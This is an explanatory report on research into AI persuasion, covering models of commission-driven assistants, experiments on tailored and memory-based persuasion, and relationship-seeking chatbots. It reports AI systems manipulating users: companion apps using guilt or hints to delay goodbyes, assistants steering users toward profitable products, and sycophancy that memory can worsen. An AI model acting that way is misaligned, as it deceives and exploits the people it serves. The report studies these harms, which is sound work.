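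The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones. The longer the user goes without bad news about a product, the more confident they become that it is good. The platform profits from this confidence because it charges exactly what the user currently thinks the product is worth.

Acemoglu and colleagues compare two situations. In the first, the platform knows no more than the user. It offers the product the user rates highest until bad news about it arrives, then offers the next. In the second, the platform has studied similar people and knows which products will look better than they are to this user at first. The user doesn't realise this, and so infers nothing from the platform's choice of what to offer.

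An example with invented numbers illustrates how this knowledge changes the platform's choice. Suppose the user gives products A and B the same 50% chance of being good, half of all bad products are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. The platform knows that A is glossy, and therefore bad, and that B is not glossy. Because no bad news about A will ever arrive, the user's estimate of the chance that A is good will climb from 50% towards 67%, and its price will climb from 50% towards 67% of what a good product is worth. B has a two-thirds chance of being good and a one-third chance that bad news will reduce its price to zero. The platform earns more by offering A, even though A is worthless.

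If the gloss wore off within days, the user would soon discover A's true quality, and the platform would earn more by offering B. The same knowledge of the user would then make the platform more helpful. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when gloss fades quickly, the platform's data raise both its profits and users' welfare. When gloss lasts, profits still rise, but users lose more than the platform gains.

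A wider range of products can make things worse when gloss lasts. With the numbers above, one product in four is glossy, so a range of two has a 44% chance of including at least one glossy product, and a range of ten has a 94% chance. The proof requires the user to start with similar opinions of all the products, so that reputation doesn't rule out the glossy ones.

The model makes the simplifying assumptions that a single platform identifies every glossy product perfectly and that users never realise what it is doing. The paper reports that the results still hold under some weaker assumptions, for instance if bad products are merely more likely than good ones to be glossy. It doesn't measure how long gloss lasts for any real product. Still, it suggests looking for harm in purchases whose drawbacks appear late, such as loans, long subscriptions and treatments for symptoms that come and go.

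### Users who catch on

In a footnote, Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that the platform could lose its advantage if users drew conclusions from what it offered. If a user treated any offer except their favourite product as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not use its data. The paper leaves open whether manipulation can persist as people get used to these systems.

Understanding the situation guarantees that advice won't leave users worse off on average than no advice. It doesn't protect them from everything, since Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge understands the situation perfectly and still convicts 60% of defendants. *Information Bargaining* (2025) compares Bayesian persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a split and the other can only accept it or walk away. The user can always ignore the assistant, so the assistant has to offer just enough to be worth listening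 to. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that people who are systematically harmed by persuasion may not be fully rational.

Users could do better by all committing in advance to buy the supplement only if they were certain it suited them. The assistant could then sell it only to the 30 people it does suit. People would struggle to keep this commitment, because a recommendation that is 60% likely to be right is worth taking once it arrives. A shopping agent that worked for the buyer and followed a fixed rule might be able to keep it.

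Users also differ in how much they notice. In *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets*, Boleslavsky and Krasteva (2025) modelled a market with savvy consumers, who can compare sellers without effort, and inexperienced ones, who can't. Sellers have a reason to be truthful because of the savvy consumers and a reason to conceal information because of the inexperienced ones. More competition helps savvy consumers but may harm inexperienced ones. An agent that could tell which users would check its claims might be honest only with them.

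### Rival assistants

If one assistant gives poor advice, a user can switch to another. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AI models, each backed by a different drug company. Each model has two goals, helping patients recover and selling its backer's drug. None is trustworthy alone, but each is biased toward a different drug. Under the paper's assumptions, the doctor can do about as well as with a single unbiased adviser if some weighted combination of the models' goals comes close to the doctor's own.

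Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extended the argument to many users and found that personalisation can help them. When providers can treat each user separately, if one serves a user badly, a rival can make that user a better offer without changing its offers to anyone else. Under a condition similar to the one in the doctor example, every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned assistant that had only the information the providers share.

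Competition between providers can fail if each has to treat all users alike. The paper gives a hypothetical example with two providers and two users who need the same information. Each provider wants to inform one of the users but cares more about keeping the other ignorant, so neither provider tells either user anything.

*Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets* (Board and Lu, 2015) models buyers who visit one seller after another. Each visit takes some effort, and each seller decides how much information to reveal. If sellers can track what a buyer has already learned, for example through cookies, then under a wide range of conditions they all reveal as little as a monopolist would. A seller that can see a buyer is already informed tells them less, so buyers gain little by shopping around. If buyers are anonymous, sellers may reveal everything as the effort of searching falls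 towards zero. But buyers will not all choose anonymity, however easy it is, because each can benefit from the anonymity of others.

Collina and colleagues assume that users know how each provider's assistant would treat them and pick the best, while Board and Lu assume that buyers have to visit a seller to find out. The sleepless woman is closer to Board and Lu's buyers, because she can't see how five other assistants would answer her question about sleep, and a new one wouldn't know about her last six months unless she told it.

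The weighted-combination condition is also hard to meet. Commissions on rival drugs may offset each other, but if every assistant earns a commission on whatever it sells, they all share a bias against advising her to buy nothing, and no combination of them removes it. Collina and colleagues tested their condition on survey data and found that mixtures of language models' answers approximated the opinions of most demographic groups quite well. Because that test concerned variety in opinions, it provides little evidence about whether the condition holds when assistants earn commissions.

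### Reputation

The assistant in the first example can sell to 60% of users only if they believe it follows its rule. Collina and colleagues treat releasing a model as a commitment to certain behaviour, since training a new one takes time and money. But an operator can change a deployed model's instructions in minutes, and users see only the recommendations.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses reports that an interested party may secretly have influenced, such as a central bank's statement about the economy. The same analysis applies if users suspect that the supplement's maker has sometimes overridden the assistant and made it recommend the supplement to everybody. If they think the chance of this is above three in seven (43%), nobody buys, even if the assistant is completely honest the rest of the time. Below that level, the assistant can compensate by recommending the supplement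 more selectively when it does follow its rule, and it still sells to 60% of users on average. Gross abuse therefore reduces sales by damaging the assistant's reputation, but in this example moderate bias doesn't reduce them.

Reputation also depends on people discovering a product's faults. *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, a shorter account of Acemoglu and colleagues' work, treats users correcting their mistakes quickly as equivalent to a product's superficial appeal, or "gloss", fading quickly. If a product's faults take years to appear, the assistant may earn its commission long before anyone complains.

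### A second opinion

An independent source of information gives users more direct protection. Suppose that all the users in the first example need to be 50% sure the supplement suits them before they buy it, and that each can check with a separate tool. The tool is right four times out of five, whether or not the supplement suits the user. The assistant's best strategy is then to recommend the supplement strongly to one user in six, who will buy it whatever the tool's result, and to leave the others just hopeful enough to buy if the result is positive. It sells to 43% of users this way, down from 60% without the tool.

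Users now gain the equivalent of 10 good purchases per 100 people, up from none. They would gain just as much from the tool alone, so the assistant still keeps any extra benefit its advice creates. If the tool were more accurate, the assistant would keep less.

This calculation assumes the assistant knows how good the tool is. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) studies a persuader that doesn't know what its audience has learned elsewhere and must infer this over repeated encounters. An assistant that remembers which recommendations a user accepted or rejected has the data to attempt this.

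## Does tailoring a message to one person make an AI more persuasive?

Language models can change people's minds without having any information about them. In the largest experiments, personal data made the models only slightly more persuasive or no more persuasive, though a few smaller experiments found bigger gains.

How persuasive tailoring appears depends largely on what the tailored message is compared with. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short messages on four political issues. Some participants read a message tailored to facts about them, such as their age, education and politics. Others read a message tailored to false facts about them, or a general one. On support for NATO, accurately tailored messages moved opinion by 5.62 percentage points, compared with 0.96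 for falsely tailored messages and 8.37 for general ones. On that issue, tailoring looks very effective only when accurate tailoring is compared with false tailoring.

Across all four issues, the average shift was 4.83 points with accurate tailoring, 3.12 with false tailoring and 6.20 with the general message. The gap between accurate tailoring and the general message could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about a reader worked no better than giving it one.

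Comparing a tailored AI with human persuaders can mislead in a similar way, because an AI that beats a human might have done so without tailoring.

### Early tests with advertisements and political messages

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reported the most optimistic early results, from four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements, for example one for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants saw both and marked which they found more effective. Extraverts tended to prefer the version written for extraverts. Preferences also matched personality for openness to experience and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. These preferences persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the advertisements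 for particular personalities.

Matching advertisements to personality had a weaker effect on how much people would pay when the test was stricter. When participants judged four advertisements one at a time, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay about $33 more for the iPhone in the advertisement aimed at extraverts. In a later study, each person saw only one version. Matching still improved the ratings, but its effect on how much people would pay was not statistically significant.

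Most of these studies compared messages that fitted a person with messages that didn't. Only the fourth compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for Nike trainers and a weekend in Rome for each of 297 people, based on the personality trait on which that person was most unusual. Matz and colleagues used a single trait because, in earlier trials, ChatGPT had added one detail after another from a fuller profile instead of combining them. They present the results as further evidence for personalisation.

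*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a similar effect in politics. Across two studies, 1,244 people rated real political advertisements from Facebook. They found an advertisement slightly more persuasive when its appeal to openness matched their own score for that trait. In a follow-up by the same group, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), pop-up warnings about the targeting did not remove the benefit of matching.

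Experiments that measured opinions and included a generic message found weaker support for microtargeting. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points in most conditions. Neither microtargeting nor a conversation with the AI clearly outperformed a single generic message.

Teeny and Matz argued that the GPT-4 result doesn't prove that AI can't improve personalised persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), noting that they had tested only one model with one style of prompt. They expected other experiments to find an advantage from tailoring.

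### Debates with GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) studied live debates rather than single messages. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues assigned 900 people a side on a question such as whether pupils should wear uniforms, and paired each person with GPT-4 or another participant for a debate of about ten minutes. Half the opponents were told the gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation of the person they were debating. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

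When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that people ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who had no data. Salvi and colleagues also expressed this result as a win rate, with GPT-4 more persuasive than the human 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. Both figures combine the effect of tailoring with any advantage GPT-4 had without it.

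Comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant difference, but the researchers had made a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026), published in September, puts the increase in odds at 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The data are therefore compatible with tailoring having no effect or more than doubling the odds. With only 50 debates in each of its 12 conditions, the experiment was too small to settle the question.

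People were harder to persuade when they already held strong opinions. On the ten topics where prior opinions were strongest, even GPT-4 with personal data had no statistically significant advantage over human debaters. Giving human debaters the six facts did not make them detectably more persuasive.

### The largest test

The most precise estimate comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). Its three experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. In the main conditions, participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

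The researchers tested three ways of personalising the models:

- They gave a model the participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations labelled with those opinions and reasons, plus nine facts such as age, gender and party.
- They used the same data to train a reward model, which scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be and picks the best.

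Across all methods and experiments, personalisation increased the shift in opinion by 0.43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. The untailored models shifted opinion by 8.5 points, so personal data made them about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than one point to the shift in any experiment.

Several other changes had larger effects.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Extra shift in opinion, in percentage points |
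|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 |
| Training a reward model for persuasion, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in initial training | 1.59 |
| Asking for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Training a reward model for persuasion, open models | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation, compared with showing a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

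Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and that prompting raised it by as much as 27%. For commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively, persuasion training added 0.63 points on average, not much more than personalisation did.

The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate. A manipulator may therefore be more persuasive using plausible falsehoods than using a profile of the target. Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that developers can fine-tune very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

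The 0.43-point figure measures only the gain from giving a model extra data about a person. Without that data, the model could still adapt to the person by answering objections they raised during the conversation. The extra 0.43 points would cost very little for a company that already holds the data.

### Two experiments on circumstances

Two experiments from 2026 tested context-based personalisation with GPT-5.4, and their results point in opposite directions.

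*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested 407 people in Britain using an invented city, Harborview, so that they could have no prior opinion about its problem. The city was planning a flood barrier, and experts recommended a budget to cover its risks. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that gave everyone the same counterarguments. For half of them, it explained these using analogies from their work, studies or hobbies, so a keen cook might have read about flood barriers in terms of recipes. The study also varied whether the assistant was neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis.

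The neutral, untailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only tailoring or only warmth made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but adding both made it about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version.

The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words added no information about the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the argument, or that the personal references made the assistant's attempt to persuade too obvious. When they adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. This fits the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because tailoring had changed the length.

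Tailoring and warmth had no detectable effect on people's decisions, despite the differences in confidence. Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

Rahman and colleagues asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three anonymous drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real, and the evidence could support any order. GPT-5.4 then argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned, regardless of what the participant thought. It followed the same six steps with everyone, such as comparing the top-ranked company with the second and admitting a strength of the second.

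Half the participants received context-based personalisation. The AI knew details such as their age, occupation, income, household, location and values, and had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the participant's life. For example, it might relate a company's steady earnings to the demands of supporting a family. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

Of the people whose AI adapted to their circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those whose AI did not adapt. The people whose AI adapted also had about twice the odds of a larger movement towards the AI's ranking.

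People who received this tailoring did not rate the AI as noticeably more trustworthy, intelligent or correct. They did report feeling more influenced, with an average score of 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others, but they were persuaded despite this awareness. A company that monitored only satisfaction scores would have missed the effect.

Context-based personalisation changed the order in which participants ranked the companies, but it did not detectably change how likely they said they were to invest in them. Participants rated this likelihood for each company from 0 to 100, and their ratings shifted towards the AI's first choice and away from its last by almost exactly the same amount with and without personalisation.

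### Matching a user's personality

Half of the participants in the stock experiment also received style-based personalisation. For an extravert, the AI wrote energetically and used exclamation marks and emojis. Of the participants who received this personalisation, 53.3% changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

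The results for each group of 60 people can be calculated from the published totals. With neither form of personalisation, 26.7% changed their ranking, compared with 43.3% with style alone, 55.0% with context alone and 63.3% with both. Matching style may therefore have led some people to change their ranking, but it didn't bring them any closer to the AI's recommendation. The average movement towards the AI's ranking was 1.22 with matched style and 1.25 without it.

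An AI seems to win people over more by agreeing with them than by matching their personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5, which was instructed to act as an extravert or an introvert and to argue for or against a position. People rated an AI that shared their opinion as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Sharing their level of extraversion had little or no effect, though introverts rated the introverted AI as less trustworthy and competent.

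These ratings suggest how sycophancy could earn trust that an agent might later use to sell something. They don't show that agreement helps an AI change anyone's mind, because the AI being rated agreed with people.

Matching an advertisement to someone's personality can also fail for particular traits. In the first of two studies in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues showed 400 people advertisements for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 and human writers had written them for people high in openness or high in neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. People high in openness gave GPT-3.5's matching advertisement an average of 4.14 out of 5 for purchase intention, while others gave it 3.69. People high in neuroticism did not rate their version higher than others did. They gave it 3.77, compared with 4.15 from everyone else, though that difference could be due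 to chance.

This study compared matched with unmatched people and AI with human writers, but it did not compare tailored advertisements with generic ones. When participants saw all four versions together, they chose AI-written advertisements 51.1% of the time and human-written ones 48.9%.

In the second study, 800 people compared AI and human advertisements that used general tactics, such as expert endorsement, and no data about the viewer. They preferred the AI's versions by 59.1% to 40.9%. This shows that AI can outdo professional advertising without personal data. It doesn't show that dropping personalisation helped, because Meguellati and colleagues also used newer models and added AI-generated pictures.

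### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

An agent could also adapt to signals that people don't know they are giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, put 24 people in a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen to defend. In two of the conversations, the model received changes in these measurements with each reply and used them to guess the person's state and choose a tone. The researchers told participants about the sensing only after the second conversation.

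Before they knew about the sensing, participants rated the sensing chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 2.33 for the ordinary one. In conversations where the participant started with a clear opinion, people moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%).

The gap in persuasiveness ratings narrowed to 0.33 points after the researchers disclosed the sensing. But they always disclosed it halfway through, so fatigue or familiarity with the task could also explain the change.

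It is unclear whether the bodily signals caused the effect. When the researchers switched off the sensing, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The chatbot also used question marks less often when it was sensing (in 68% of its replies on average, compared with 92% when it was not), so people may have responded to a more assertive style. Giving the chatbot the same instructions with someone else's heart rate would have been a better test. With 24 participants, the size of the effect is also very uncertain.

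### Why the results conflict

The table sets out six of the experiments that compared tailored AI persuasion with an untailored version.

| Experiment | Personal data | What people did | Effect of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Up to nine demographic and political facts | Read one political message | No gain |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Debated a social or political question | Possible gain, not significant |
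| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Discussed a political issue | Small gain |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | Judged a fictional flood budget | Less persuasive without warmth; decisions not detectably changed |
| Rahman and colleagues | Demographics, income, household and values | Ranked three investments | Large gain in changed rankings |
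| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Defended an opinion | Apparent gain, very small sample |

Some earlier claims for personalisation came from studies that did not include an untailored AI for comparison. Yazan and colleagues describe three political experiments by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation seemed to be the chatbots' most effective strategy. In a fourth experiment, Lin and colleagues added a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and found that personalisation made no significant difference. Similarly, in a well-known study, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, but every treated participant had a personalised conversation, so the reduction may have come more from the evidence the AI presented than from its knowledge of the person.

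The kind of data probably matters more than the amount. Income and household affect how much financial risk someone can afford, so relating a share to those facts gives that person a reason to see it differently. Someone's hobby has no bearing on a flood budget. Age and gender fall in between, since they may indicate a person's views on NATO but don't provide an argument about it. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 57 studies in which tailored print materials were better at changing health behaviour, another area where personal circumstances often affect decisions.

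A tailored message may also be based on wrong assumptions about its readers. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the views of particular groups inaccurately, or reduced each group to its most common view. A message written for a young Democrat might then annoy one who didn't fit the stereotype.

Prior opinions only partly explain when tailoring works. Understandably, GPT-4 struggled to change strongly held views in the debates. But tailoring backfired in Harborview, where nobody had an opinion beforehand, and it worked on investors who had just ranked the companies and were fairly confident in their choices.

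The quality of the generic argument probably matters more. As in the example with three supplement pitches, a profile adds less to a good generic pitch than to a weak one. Modern language models write good generic pitches, and the untailored models in the largest test moved opinion by 8.5 points. In the stock experiment, by contrast, the AI without either kind of personalisation had to use a flat tone and a fixed sequence of arguments. It still persuaded some people, but a livelier untailored AI might have closed part of the gap with the personalised versions.

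The choice of outcome measure can also reverse a study's conclusion. In Harborview, tailoring changed confidence but not decisions. In the stock experiment, it changed rankings but not willingness to invest. In the iPhone studies, it raised people's ratings of an advertisement more reliably than the price they would pay. Ratings are the weakest evidence of the three, because someone can like an advertisement without buying anything.

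Finally, small experiments produce noisy results. The stock experiment was well designed and had a clear main finding, but it had only 240 participants and used one unusual task. Until other researchers repeat it with different decisions, it is evidence that tailoring can have a large effect, but weaker evidence of how large the effect usually is.

### What short experiments miss

Most profiles in these experiments came from a questionnaire, so participants had supplied the facts themselves and often knew exactly what the AI could know. Of the six experiments in the table, only the headset study used information that people could not easily have described, such as how their pupils changed as they listened. None of the experiments gave an AI years of a person's real conversations, so real assistants may have a much larger data advantage.

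Participants also had no history of good advice from the AI and little reason to fear losing its company. They were typically paid volunteers who talked to it for ten minutes or less about a subject that researchers had picked. Trust built over months might make tailoring more persuasive, or it might make tailoring unnecessary if people came to accept whatever the assistant recommended.

An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a few people moved a lot and most did not move at all, so the average can hide the people most at risk. In the stock experiment, 52.0% of less experienced investors changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of more experienced ones, although this difference was also not statistically significant after correction. The experiment showed no reliable sign that tailoring itself worked better on less experienced investors, but it was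 not designed to test that.

These studies measured persuasion, which includes fair persuasion. The AI that discussed shares in terms of someone's family budget may have helped that person think about their priorities. Since there was no correct ranking, the experiment can't show whether people's choices got better or worse. The researchers also didn't instruct the AI to find and exploit people's insecurities, so its success is weak evidence of how well such tactics would work.

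The experiments also left out most of what a commercial agent would do with a profile. Researchers randomly chose who would hear a message, and people heard it whenever they happened to take part. A company can use its data to decide whom to approach, which product to mention and when. For the sleepless woman, a supplement advertisement written in her own words might work only slightly better than a generic one. Showing her either version at two in the morning, after a bad night, could make a much bigger difference, but none of these experiments tested that.

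## Do repeated conversations and memory make users easier to influence?

The sleepless woman had talked to her assistant for six months, while most participants in the persuasion experiments talked to an AI for less than half an hour. Longer trials have found that people grow closer to an AI they talk to every day, whether or not it remembers them. Researchers know much less about what an agent could get people to do once they feel close to it.

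### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, set a topic for each day, such as planning a difficult conversation. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot:

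- The control version kept nothing from one day to the next.
- The memory version received a summary of the person's earlier conversations.
- The survey version received a profile that Gemini had written from a long questionnaire about the person's personality, values, politics and recent life events.

With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it as more useful and more competent. These ratings rose at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation did not add to the increase.

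Akbulut and colleagues preregistered five questions, meaning that they publicly recorded them before running the trial. They also explored many other outcomes. On average, one in 20 tests on pure noise will give a positive result at the usual 5% threshold. The researchers corrected for such false positives in the preregistered results but not in the exploratory ones, which are therefore weaker evidence.

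| Outcome | Type of test | Personalised groups compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | Preregistered | No difference detected |
| Accepting impossible suggestions | Preregistered | No difference detected |
| Self-reported disclosure | Preregistered | No difference detected |
| Comfort asking for advice | Preregistered | No difference for chatbots; survey group more comfortable asking experts |
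| Regret | Preregistered | No difference detected |
| Usefulness of the chatbot | Exploratory | No difference detected |
| Taking the chatbot's advice | Exploratory | Lower in both groups after the first session |
| Personal details counted in messages | Exploratory | Rose faster with memory |
| Accepting plausible suggestions | Exploratory | Slightly higher with memory |

The result for plausible suggestions comes from a task after the final session, in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household item. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more than the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen member of the memory group would have accepted more suggestions than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 55% of the time. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 37 tests, and the researchers made roughly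 30 exploratory comparisons, so this result may be due to chance. Accepting a plausible suggestion is also often sensible.

The result for disclosure matters more, if it holds up, because memory might lead people to supply more of the data it stores. Participants in the memory group revealed more personal details as the week went on, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate than other participants did. Their average disclosure over the whole week was higher than the control group's, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

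Both personalised groups took less advice at first. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found it presumptuous that a model seemed to know them so early. That can't explain the memory group's result, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. According to a footnote in the paper, the personalised chatbots also had different instructions, which may have made their advice less appealing. The survey group's uptake of advice then rose faster than the control group's and had largely caught up by the fifth day.

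The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of about 0.30 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller effects of personalisation.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

An agent's manner seems to affect users' attachment more than its memory does. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model behaved as though it wanted a relationship with the user. At the high end, it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed personal interest in the user. At the low end, it was cold and formal.

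The researchers controlled how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a list of numbers that shifts a model's internal state in a chosen direction. They trained the vector on about 16,000 examples that contrasted relationship-seeking replies with relationship-avoiding ones. At one layer, the software replaces the model's internal state h with h + λv, where v is the vector and λ sets the strength. The trial used five values of λ from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. Users can often talk a model out of a written instruction to be friendly, but in tests the steered model kept behaving the same way when users asked it to change.

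In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional or political topics and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

On scales from 0 to 100, people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI felt 10 points more understood than those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. They were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. These effects peaked when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking (λ = 0.5). The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of about 0.28, so ordinary assistants may already have some of these effects.

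However, the relationship-seeking AI's advantage in engagement over the relationship-avoiding one fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Sadness at parting rose over the month, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. About 23% of participants grew sadder at parting while liking the AI less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues describe as a sign of dependency. The label sounds more alarming than the evidence, because the classification counted changes of any size. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern.

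The relationship-seeking AI briefly improved people's mood, but this benefit shrank over the month. The AI had no detectable effect on their emotional health or social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Memory made little difference, although participants clearly noticed it. They scored the AI 84 out of 100 for seeming to remember them when it had memory, and 33 when it didn't. Memory made the AI seem about 3 points more like a friend and 4.5 points more conscious, but no more likeable, engaging or helpful. Even without memory, people felt that the relationship-seeking AI was more personalised than the relationship-avoiding one, so a warm manner can apparently create some of the feeling of being known.

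Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI each week, and whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. These tasks could show whether people attached to the AI are easier to influence, but the researchers are saving the results for a separate paper.

### Replies that delay a goodbye

Some companion chatbots already try to keep people talking when they want to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. The researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, neediness or hints that the user would miss something.

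The audit found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. It found none in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. This shows that a companion app can avoid manipulation, but the audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies or whether their models learned to produce them in training.

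De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people by having 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. Participants could leave at once and didn't know they would be paid for staying longer.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
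|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The hint kept people about six times as long as the neutral farewell, although that was only 82 seconds more. Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to guilt or enjoyment. Many people stayed to be polite, and three-quarters of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave.

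These replies used no personal data and didn't depend on a long relationship with the user. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Other participants who read the replies were more inclined to abandon the app because of the grabbing and pleading, but not because of the hint. A company that watched only for complaints would therefore have little reason to remove the hint, its most effective tactic.

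### Memory and sycophancy

Memory might also affect users indirectly by making an agent more agreeable, since people tend to trust an AI that shares their opinions. After withdrawing a ChatGPT update that flattered users and encouraged their anger and doubts, OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad increase.

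Later tests found an increase in excessive agreement in several models. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of everyday chatbot use from 38 American students. They gave five models a memory profile of each student and asked for advice on personal dilemmas. The profiles increased excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change. Llama did become more agreeable after long artificial conversations unrelated to the user, so a long input can have this effect even when it isn't personal.

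*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) counted agreement as inappropriate only when users were wrong or needed to hear a qualification. Across 14 models, putting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Length did not cause this increase, since a long analytical text slightly lowered the rate. A conversation with a different invented user also raised it, which suggests that models become more agreeable partly because the context is personal, even when it describes someone else.

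Memory software can make the problem much worse by leaving out parts of a conversation. Suppose the woman says that wine helps her sleep, and the assistant explains that alcohol makes sleep worse. The memory system might save "User finds that wine helps her sleep" and discard the correction. Months later, the assistant would see only her mistaken belief.

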